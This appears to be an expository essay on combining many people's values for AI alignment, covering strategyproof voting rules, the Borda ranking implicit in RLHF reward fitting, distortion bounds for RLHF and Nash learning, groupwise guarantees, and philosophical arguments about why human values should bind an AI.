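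Keeping several value systems is clearly better than combining them when different people can have different outcomes. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each drive their own car, a navigation app has no reason to find a compromise between them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) presents this as an advantage of pluralistic approaches to alignment, which let stakeholders set their own targets instead of requiring a single one.

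But a city can't build a different bypass for each group of residents. When a decision affects everybody, someone has to combine the groups' value systems, which raises all the same problems as combining individuals' value systems. Even private choices may affect others, since the people who live beside the road have to breathe Cleo's exhaust fumes. Grouping can still help decision-makers see which disagreements they are settling and who loses.

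### False reports

Everything so far assumes that people report their values honestly, but under *p* = ∞, Ana has a reason to misreport hers. Her true weight is 0.5, and the result is 0.75, which sends everyone through the city. If she claims her weight is 0.4, the midpoint falls to 0.7 and she gets the motorway. Ben, who had no influence when he was honest, could do the same.

One person in a million can shift the mean by at most a millionth of the range, but under *p* = ∞ anyone willing to take an extreme position can move the result a lot, whatever the size of the group. In the European data, if the Czech Republic had reported 0 instead of 0.22, the midpoint would have been 0.47, and permissiveness would have beaten religiosity across 34 countries.

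A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule accepts any rankings and chooses a single winner from at least three possible ones, either somebody can sometimes gain by lying or one person's top choice always wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this result alongside Arrow's as one of the basic limits on designing rules for group decisions.

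As with Arrow's theorem, restricting the domain can avoid the problem. When people choose a single weight and prefer results closer to their own, the median is strategyproof. Cleo can't raise the median by exaggerating, because she is already above it, and claiming a weight below 0.6 could only move it further from her own. This is a good argument for *p* = 1, but it doesn't extend easily to more values. If three people each put all their weight on a different value, the median weight of every value is zero.

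Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features of an AI's behaviour. Under this assumption, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite result from a menu that depends only on other people's reports.

The travellers' example shows why the median passes this test and the midpoint fails. With Ana at 0.5 and Ben at 0.6, Cleo can move the median anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, so that range is her menu. If she reports her weight honestly, she gets 0.6, the item closest to it. Under the midpoint rule, with Ben at 0.6 and Cleo at 1.0, Ana's menu runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Her favourite item is 0.5, but an honest report gets her 0.75.

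The menu description is exact, but it doesn't list usable rules. Finding an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility is an old open problem, even for lotteries over a few options. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study particular families of rules. In one, called voting by issues, people vote separately on each question the AI might face, and more votes for an answer never make it less likely. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the direction of each vote counts.

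One way to combine many value systems is random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A single model can come as close as desired to the same results in expectation, so developers don't need to train one model per person. But random dictatorship ignores how much people care. If nearly everyone slightly prefers an answer that would badly hurt a few people, the system will nearly always choose it. In the worst case, it achieves almost none of the possible utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses of utility in four sets of real preferences, covering kidneys, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. However, the people who supplied those preferences had nothing to gain from lying, so the data don't show how often people would try to gain by lying.

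In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single dishonest labeller can do unlimited damage to total utility under existing RLHF methods. They also showed that, with *k* labellers, any method that removes every incentive to lie will sometimes do *k* times worse than the best policy. They propose estimating each labeller's preferences separately and then taking a median, which leaves labellers with little to gain from lying when there is enough data.

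Other researchers train neural networks to act as the rule and penalise them whenever someone could have gained by lying. An and Du warn that this can give false reassurance, because the training program has to search for the most profitable lie to calculate the penalty, and a weak search will miss it. The rule then seems to resist lying in testing but fails when somebody finds a better lie. Developers who rely on such a rule should at least test it with a stronger search than the one used in training, and pay outsiders to try to manipulate it.

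## What training on pairwise comparisons does with disagreement

In RLHF, developers fit one reward function to many annotators' comparisons, as if all the answers came from one person whose choices are somewhat random. When annotators have different values, the reward function still gives a single ranking of replies, so fitting it settles their disagreements by some voting rule, whether or not the developers know which one.

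### The voting rule inside the reward function

The rule is close to one that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that pooled Bradley–Terry rewards rank replies in the same order as their Borda scores.

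For a fixed prompt, let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of people who prefer reply *y* to reply *z*, and let *D* be the distribution from which developers draw replies for comparison. Then

Borda(*y*) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*</sub>[*P*(*y* ≻ *z*)].

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so the developers know every *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) exactly. It also assumes an unrestricted reward function, which can give each reply any score regardless of the other replies' scores.

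The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to a reply's reward *r*(*y*) can improve the match between predictions and answers, so the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is zero. Writing σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>) for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, this condition becomes

E<sub>*z*∼*D*</sub>[σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))] = Borda(*y*).

The fitted model therefore matches every reply's average win rate, even if it gets the win rates for particular pairs wrong. The left side of the equation is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF.

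Suppose users ask a chatbot how to fix a computer error. Reply A is short and technical, reply B explains every step, and reply C is the same as B but with a long, useless introduction. Experienced users make up 60 per cent of the population and rank the replies A, B, C. The rest are beginners, who rank them B, C, A. If people always choose according to their rankings, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C. B wins only 40 per cent against A but every comparison with C, so its average is 70 per cent and it gets the highest reward. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won.

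This violates Arrow's independence condition, but that is not always a fault. Borda scores favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority likes best, and here that helps the beginners. Critics object that the same tendency rewards bland replies. A more serious problem is that the winner depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include, which has nothing to do with anybody's values. Some developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces Copeland's rule instead, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Reply A would then come first, but again nobody would have decided that it should.

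### How strong preferences become ordinary votes

Suppose now that there are only two replies, A and B, and that people would rate their usefulness from 0 to 1 as follows:

| | Share of users | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Beginners | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

B is almost twice as useful on average, because experienced users only slightly prefer A and beginners can't use it at all. Developers see comparisons, though, not ratings. Assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and picks A with probability σ(*β*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))), where *u* is their rating and *β* measures how consistently they choose. The outcome then depends on *β*:

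| *β* | Experienced users pick A | Beginners pick B | A wins overall | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 42% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% | B |
| 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 53% | A |

Once *β* is above about 16, RLHF prefers the reply that is worse on average. More consistent annotators make the result worse because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Beginners' preference is ten times as strong as experienced users'. At *β* = 1, experienced users are about 2.5 percentage points away from an even split and beginners are 23 points away, so the stronger preference has roughly nine times the effect. At *β* = 20, the figures are 38 and 50 points, so the stronger preference has only about 1.3 times the effect, because beginners already pick B almost every time.

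When *t* is small, the logistic function σ(*t*) is close to 1/2 + *t*/4. So when choices are noisy, B's win rate is roughly 1/2 plus *β*/4 times its advantage in average utility. For larger *t* the curve flattens, and the win rate no longer follows average utility.

Noise in people's choices helps show how strong their preferences are only if they make more mistakes when they care less. Participants in the kidney experiments mostly did, but the annotator who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 was probably not expressing a weak preference. Random clicking moves everyone's choices towards an even split, however much they care.

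Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not fix the error at *β* = 20. A would also win 53 per cent of the time if every user rated it 0.006 higher than B, and in that population A really would be the better reply. More generally, Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with different average utilities can produce identical win rates unless the chance of choosing a reply rises linearly with its advantage in utility.

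Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the bias in another way. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and that the differences between compared replies follow a bell curve. The pooled fit is then a weighted average of people's values, in which each person's influence grows with the variance of their choices. Someone who picks the same side 99 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with about 0.24 for someone who does so 62 per cent of the time, so strong preferences get less weight. Fitting a model to each person separately and adding up the results has the opposite bias.

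The pooled fit seems to limit the influence of the people who care most, rather than ignore them as Aouad and colleagues conclude. In their formula, a person's weight shrinks as their preference grows stronger, but the weight is multiplied by the preference, and the product levels off instead of falling to zero. A beginner who cares enormously about reply B therefore still affects the result, by at most one vote.

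One proposed method fits only the direction of the majority's preference on each pair, not its size. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility, so the method ranks options correctly. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, its rankings differed from the population's average preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF. But the method would still choose A at *β* = 20, because utilities are not spread symmetrically when a large group has a mild preference and a smaller group has a strong one. Developers should be most cautious about the symmetry assumption when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

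### How bad the average can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a concept from voting theory. Let *U*(π) be the average utility that people get from policy π, with each person's utilities between 0 and 1. The distortion of a training method *f* is

dist(*f*) = sup [max<sub>π</sub> *U*(π) / *U*(π<sub>*f*</sub>)],

where π<sub>*f*</sub> is the policy that the method produces with unlimited comparisons, and "sup" means the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average. In the example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9, so RLHF's distortion at *β* = 20 is at least that. The definition adds up utilities across people, as Harsanyi's theorem recommends, and so takes for granted that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's.

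If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e<sup>−*β*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*β*</sup>)

when there are many possible replies. This unavoidable factor is 1.08 at *β* = 1, 2.53 at *β* = 5 and 10 at *β* = 20.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which reply is best. Suppose that *β* = 20 and that 9 per cent of people rate one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91 per cent rate the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.01. The special reply's average utility is then about ten times as high as any other's. The 9 per cent always choose it, and the rest prefer the others so weakly that they still choose it 45 per cent of the time. Overall it wins half its comparisons, and so does every other reply. A method given only these even splits can find the special reply only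 by luck.

A factor of ten is large, but noise makes the problem much more manageable than it is in classical voting theory, which assumes people never make mistakes. Under that assumption, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best randomised rules get worse as the number of options grows.

The proof fails for some methods when each person makes several comparisons, because people who favor the special reply can be identified by their repeated choices of it. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to methods, including RLHF, that give little probability to a reply that loses every head-to-head contest. Methods that track individuals can do better. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population. Other researchers have asked people to pick the best of three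 replies, or recorded how long they take to answer. Recording who made each comparison is probably the cheapest of these improvements, at least where each annotator already makes many comparisons.

Even then, developers can't infer *β* directly from people's choices, because a consistent person with a mild preference chooses the same way as an erratic person with a strong one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

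One alternative to RLHF skips the reward function. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy by making it compete against other policies for people's approval. If *P*(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a reply from π to one from π′, the method looks for

argmax<sub>π</sub> min<sub>π′</sub> *P*(π ≻ π′),

the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side in a game can gain by changing its strategy alone.

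For a single prompt with a fixed list of replies, this policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that reply, and otherwise it randomises. For the three travellers whose majority preferences formed a cycle, Nash learning would choose each road a third of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three roads the same reward, which would not show that anyone disagreed.

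Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning exactly matches the unavoidable factor. Both competitors face the same rules, so the equilibrium policy π<sub>N</sub> wins at least half its comparisons with any opponent, including the policy π\* with the highest average utility. The other step is to bound the curved logistic function with straight lines. For any two replies *x* and *y*, the overall win rate satisfies

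*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) − 1/2 ≤ *β*[*U*(*x*)/4 − *ℓU*(*y*)],

where *ℓ* = (σ(*β*) − 1/2)/*β*. Here 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and *ℓ* is its average slope between 0 and *β*. If *x* comes from π<sub>N</sub> and *y* from π\*, the left side is at least zero on average. It follows that *U*(π\*)/*U*(π<sub>N</sub>) is at most 1/(4*ℓ*), which equals the unavoidable factor.

Nash learning has the best worst case, but it can still do worse than RLHF in particular cases. With *β* = 20 and only replies A and B, both methods choose A. If we add reply C, which experienced users rate 0.4 and beginners 0.9, Nash learning still chooses A, because A beats B in 53 per cent of comparisons and C in 59 per cent. RLHF switches to B, the more useful reply, because B's average win rate is 68 per cent and A's is 56 per cent. Voting theorists would say that Nash learning respects the majority, but in this population the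 majority's favourite is the worse choice on average.

### Whether RLHF is much worse

Gölz and colleagues show that when nothing restricts the final policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor. At *β* = 20, that bound would be 100. For large *β*, RLHF's distortion is at least about *β*, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

In practice, developers also keep the trained policy close to a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model they started from. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) over all replies *y*. If they limit this distance, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*.

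In an example with *β* = 10, all but two people in 10,000 rate a popular reply at 1, a passable reply at 0.1 and a niche reply at 0. Those two rate the niche reply at 1 and the others at 0. The popular reply appears in the comparisons about 100,000 times as often as each of the others, so the fit ranks the other two almost entirely by how often they beat it. The passable reply beats it about 22 times in 100,000. The niche reply beats it about 25 times, because of the two people in 10,000 who prefer it, and therefore gets a higher reward than the passable one.

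This would not matter if the chatbot could learn to give the popular reply. But suppose the starting model almost never gives that reply and splits its answers evenly between the passable and niche replies. A tight KL limit then allows training to shift answers between those two, but not to the popular reply. RLHF shifts them to the niche reply, which has an average utility of 0.0002, 1/500 of the passable reply's 0.1.

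Gölz and colleagues also show that if developers choose the two replies in each pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion can have no limit, even for a fixed *β*. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, and its ranking could be very sensitive to which models are compared with each other.

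Nika Haghtalab, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote a more favourable assessment of RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards to prevent extreme values, and attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues had left this possibility open.

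Let *B* be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between these two frequencies. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to *βB*, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example above, the starting model gives the passable reply about 50,000 times as often as the comparisons include it, so *B* is at least about 11. If the comparisons come from the starting model itself, distortion is at most proportional to *β*, which is the best possible up to a constant. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

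Both papers can be right, because they make different assumptions about where the comparisons come from. Developers who ask people to compare replies from the model they are about to train should be close to the favourable case. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's replies may not be, and should check how often the new model would produce similar replies. But the ordinary loss remains even when the compared replies match the model's own. There was no mismatch in the example with replies A and B, and RLHF still lost almost half the available utility.

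### Guarantees for each group

A policy can have high average utility and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start from the fact that chatbots with user accounts often know something about the person asking. A chatbot that knew who was a beginner could give B to beginners and A to everyone else. Average utility would then be 0.76, higher than if everyone got the same reply.

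Groupwise learning from human feedback trains one policy whose replies depend on which groups a user belongs to. Each group's distortion is measured against the single policy that would suit that group best. With enough data, the method keeps every group's distortion within the unavoidable factor at the same time. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply and the KL limit allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

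Developers can run Nash learning separately on groups that don't overlap. Overlapping groups are harder because someone may be young, a parent and an expert, but can receive only one reply. The method keeps a specialist policy for each group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the specialists for that user's groups. After every comparison, it updates the relevant specialists and their weights. The smaller a group is, the more comparisons developers must collect overall, because the error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons its own members make.

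Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained the method on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility using the ratings of people left out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
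|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Picking a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility across the population, but it left the worst-served group further from its best option than random choice did. A second test, on AI-generated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, gave 1.07 for groupwise learning and 1.36 for Nash learning.

In both tests the simulated people always chose the option they rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite *β*. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case, so the good results do not confirm it. With *β* at 4, where the theorem does apply, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 and 1.27. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement, after some exposure to the data. People who disagree about coffee can drink different coffees, but groupwise learning, like other ways of keeping several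 value systems, can't help with a decision that affects everybody.

### Near-duplicate answers

Because Borda scores average over the replies in the comparison set, they also depend on how many versions of each reply the set contains. Language models easily produce dozens of paraphrases of one answer. Suppose that B beats A in 60 per cent of comparisons, and that a third reply, D, only tells the user to contact support:

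| | Win rate against the other | Win rate against D | Average with one copy of D | Average with two copies of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 75% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Adding a paraphrase of D puts A ahead of B, even though nobody has changed their mind. The reward now partly reflects how often the model happened to suggest contacting support.

Halpern and colleagues describe a formal test that Procaccia and colleagues devised for this problem. A method passes if it is robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a reply close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the others. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails the test. The proposed repair weights each reply by the share of the space of possible replies that lies closer to it than to any other. Two paraphrases of D would then split D's weight, which would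 restore B's lead. The weighted method passes the test if people's preferences change smoothly between similar replies.

The guarantee depends on how developers measure closeness. Software may rate two medical answers as almost identical when they differ only in the word "not", but users would not consider them duplicates. Nash learning avoids part of the problem because exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies still can.

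### When the reward contradicts everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that every reply can have its own score. Real reward functions must also score replies that nobody has compared, so developers calculate the score from features of the reply. This restriction can cause a failure that no standard voting rule has. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) that the fitted reward can rank one reply above another that every annotator prefers.

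Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and a clarity score from 0 to 100. Sixty per cent of annotators always prefer the longer reply and 40 per cent the shorter one. When two replies are equally long, everyone prefers the clearer one. If annotators compare every pair of these four replies, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the following rewards, measured from the first reply:

| Reply | Words | Clarity | Fitted reward |
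|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 51 | −0.006 |
| Third | 200 | 50 | 0.26 |
| Fourth | 400 | 100 | 0.51 |

The second reply gets a lower reward than the first, although every annotator prefers it. The fourth reply causes this error. It is much longer than the third, but both beat the first in 60 per cent of comparisons. A weighted sum can't represent extra length ceasing to matter, so fitting the model to the fourth reply's modest success gives clarity a negative weight. The only evidence that people like clarity comes from the first two replies, whose clarity differs by just one point, so it hardly affects the overall fit. A model with a separate score for every reply would have ranked the second above the first.

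Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to richer reward functions. A more flexible model therefore does not necessarily avoid the problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy also found, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises, that suitable weights on the comparisons can make the Bradley–Terry fit respect unanimous preferences, and follow the majority's preferences when these form a consistent ranking. Following the majority isn't always desirable, as replies A and B showed, but it is hard to think of a good reason to overrule everyone. Developers can check whether a reward function overrules unanimous preferences by keeping some pairs on which all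 their annotators agree out of training, and counting how often the reward function ranks them the wrong way round.

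## Why people's values should bind an AI

A developer could avoid every failure described so far, measuring people's values accurately and combining them by a defensible rule. The letting agency imagined earlier did this, and its survey showed that most of the town would rather not have immigrant neighbours. A more accurate survey would describe the town's preferences better, but it wouldn't settle whether the agency's software ought to turn immigrants away.

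### The missing premise

To get from the survey to the software, the developer needs an argument like this:

1. People value X.
2. An AI ought to promote what people value.
3. Therefore, an AI ought to promote X.

Without the middle line the argument is invalid, because "ought" appears in the conclusion but not in the premises. In 1739 David Hume drew attention to this kind of gap between descriptive statements, which report how things are, and normative statements, which guide action. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) uses a recent formulation by the philosopher Daniel Singer, that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. For example, "few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is ethical.

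The word "relevantly" excludes a logical trick. If few people tell the truth, it follows that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical, simply because the first half is true. This conclusion mentions ethics but gives no support to the claim about deception. Kim and Donaldson therefore also ask whether the premises ground the conclusion. For premises *p* and conclusion *c*,

not N(*p*) → not N(*c*) or not G(*c*),

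where N means "contains something normative" and G means "*p* alone grounds it". If the premises are purely descriptive, the conclusion is either not normative or groundless.

The same gap exists outside AI. A doctor can't infer "I should prescribe this drug" from "this drug lowers blood pressure" without assuming that the patient's health matters. Nobody disputes that assumption, but the assumption that an AI ought to promote what people value is much more controversial. It is also easy to overlook, because "values" can mean either what people regard as desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which they can't.

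### Whether an AI ought to copy what people value

Kim and colleagues call the general premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values "unacceptable on its face". Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks. Kim and Donaldson add that the premise defeats itself, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. An AI that followed people's values would have to respect that preference too, and so stop copying their values.

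These objections are stronger against an AI that copies people's behaviour than against one that follows their values. Most drivers sometimes speed, but few would want a car that learned from them to speed past schools. The premise also isn't self-defeating if it concerns people's views about how an AI should act, since someone can consistently want an AI to behave better than people do. Slavery is harder to answer, because many slaveholders didn't regard it as a lapse and would have wanted machines to help enforce it.

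A defender could make the weaker claim that people's values give an AI *some* reason to act, which stronger reasons can outweigh. This is more plausible and is enough for most questions about routes. But to apply it, the developer needs to know what counts as a stronger reason, and they can't learn that from a record of people's values.

Developers often remove bad examples from the data. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep right by watching pedestrians, and Kim and colleagues observe that this worked because the pedestrians behaved well. On a crowded New York pavement, the same method might have produced what they call a "demon wheelchair". Choosing polite pedestrians is sensible, but the developers who choose them are then setting the standard and should defend it openly.

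Even the design of a survey can include such a choice. The Moral Machine website asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when a crash is unavoidable, and has collected more than 30 million responses from over 180 countries. Its scenarios leave out race and ethnicity. Kim and colleagues consider this omission an ethical decision. They argue that the resulting value system is neither culturally accurate, because it conceals people's prejudices, nor ethically grounded, because nobody has evaluated the other preferences it records.

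An alternative to treating people's values as the ethical standard is to start from ethical principles and use those values as evidence of whether an action satisfies them. One principle is that an agent's reasons justify an action only if the agent can rationally believe those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because the shop doesn't guard it fails this test, since the shop would install security if everyone with that reason stole. Whether a driver passes the test by pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap depends on the place. Where other drivers expect this and make room, the practice works even when everyone follows it. A self-driving car would therefore need to know what local drivers consider acceptable, although their opinion would not be its ethical standard.

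This is a good account of how facts about values can matter without being decisive. Kim and colleagues replace one undefended premise with several more plausible ones, but they say they don't aim to defend these principles in detail, and the principles are controversial. For instance, the test's result can depend on how an agent describes its reasons, though they try to limit this by requiring the most general reasons the agent accepts.

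### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, combines the gap with two other problems: human values are plural and often incommensurable, and any fixed description of them will stop fitting as technology and society change. Spizzirri calls the combination the "specification trap" and concludes that specifying human values completely appears impossible in principle. In RLHF, for example, an annotator's click records what one person preferred in one context, but training treats the pattern of clicks as if it reflected ethical truth.

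A 2026 revision of the paper considers several ways out of the trap. Developers could ask people how they want conflicts between their values resolved, but these "meta-preferences" are also values, and people disagree about them too. Constructivist philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard hold that moral truths result from a rational procedure, which a developer might try to build into an AI. But constructivists disagree about the procedure, and data about behaviour can't show who is right. More frequent retraining doesn't help with this part of the trap, because newer data are no more normative than older data.

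The is–ought gap means that some premise has to rest on argument instead of data. That is true of every guide to action, including the doctor's, so it is not a reason to give up on learned values. Spizzirri would rather let an AI's values develop through interaction with other agents, but acknowledges that this also relies on normative assumptions. The is–ought gap therefore does not favour that approach, though the other two problems may.

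It is hard to aim an AI directly at moral facts instead of people's values, because philosophers who believe in moral facts disagree about what they are. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if there are objective moral values and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with those values whether or not its designers want it to. People's values would then not bind the AI, though they could still be evidence about the objective ones. But nobody has a test for whether a system has found objective values or has merely absorbed the biases in its data.

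In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel adds the political objection that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason. Building it into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. This suggests that a better reason to respect people's values is that people have to live with what the AI does, whether or not their values are correct.

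### What alignment researchers assume

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers to find which theories of value the field relies on. The researchers began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. At least two people read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

| Finding | Share of papers |
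|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe "values" | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Maximise a utility function | 87% |
| Don't say which group's values the AI should follow | 91% |

Most of this research therefore seems to assume that an AI ought to satisfy people's actual preferences, without stating or defending that premise. One of the few papers to discuss it said that preventing catastrophic outcomes didn't require solving hard philosophical questions about values. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, as long as somebody else answers those questions before anyone uses the result as a general standard.

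The percentages need some caution. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback or training a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, so the sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences. The researchers report that readers agreed around 85 per cent of the time on average, but the figures in their table average about 70. Readers agreed on 84 to 89 per cent of papers when judging measurability, preferences and utility, but only about half the time when judging whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. The researchers also infer too much from the mathematics when they say that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to believing that values are individual, static and all of one kind. An engineer can maximise a reward function because it works well enough for a chatbot, without believing that it captures what anyone values.

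### Actual preferences

The simplest argument for following people's actual preferences is that people usually know their own lives best. If Cleo drives to work alone and wants the quickest route, a navigation app should give her that route unless there is a good reason not to.

Gabriel raises three problems with satisfying people's preferences. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because of addiction or because they don't know the consequences. They also have preferences about how others live, including malicious ones. And people adapt to bad circumstances, so those who have had little may learn not to want more. Someone who has lived beside a motorway for thirty years may say that the noise is fine. A planner that tries to satisfy preferences will send more traffic past her house than past the houses of people who are used to quiet.

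A defender can reply that an AI should count only preferences about a person's own life, a restriction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended in the debate about utilitarianism. The town's wish to keep immigrants out would then not count. The restriction is attractive, but it further assumes that each person has an equal claim to live as they choose. It also does not help the woman beside the motorway, whose preference concerns only her own home.

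Another reply treats preferences as evidence of welfare. Kim and colleagues accept preferences as a rough indicator of welfare but insist that the two are different. An AI would then follow preferences when they are good evidence and overrule them when they are not. This handles all three problems better, but it makes welfare the standard instead of preferences, and somebody has to judge when a person is wrong about their own welfare.

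### What people would want if they knew more

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposes that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The standard still comes from Lonnie, so it is not simply somebody else's opinion about what is good for him.

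In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare the life of a monk with that of a racing driver, a person may have to experience both. But living one life changes how a person experiences the other, so their preference could depend on which came first. If they forgot each life before starting the next, they would never have all the information at once. Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone who had absorbed so much information might have become a very different person. It is then unclear why the informed person's wishes should have authority over the original person's.

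Both objections are serious when the question is how to live, but they matter much less for small corrections. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, and a traveller choosing a route needs accurate fuel figures. Developers can also give people the missing information and see whether they accept the correction. This answers Rosati's worry because the actual person has the final say, though the defence weakens as the informed person becomes less like the actual one.

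Better information also doesn't make people kinder. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also have worthwhile goals, so someone who neglects their health and friends to count blades of grass is making a mistake. But philosophers disagree about which goals rationality requires, so a developer who relied on this reply would again be imposing a contested theory.

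### Judgements that survive reflection

In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people start from their moral judgements and adjust their judgements about particular cases, their general principles and their background theories until all of them fit together. Someone in the town might believe that the agency should turn immigrants away, and also that nobody should be refused a home because of where they were born, and would have to revise at least one of these beliefs. If an AI ought to follow the judgements that remain after this process, the agency surveyed people too early, before they had resolved such conflicts.

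However, consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. The resident could abandon the principle, keep the prejudice, and be consistent but wrong. Defenders reply that background theories help, since a prejudice often depends on false beliefs about how immigrants behave. They also point out that any argument about ethics has to start from something people find credible. These replies show that the method is worth using, but not that two careful people would reach the same result. If they don't, someone still has to combine their judgements.

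Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could help compare principles, invent counterexamples and find inconsistencies, but warns that a model may produce a polished reconciliation where people still disagree. Developers should therefore ask the people concerned whether they recognise the final position as their own, and keep a record of those who don't.

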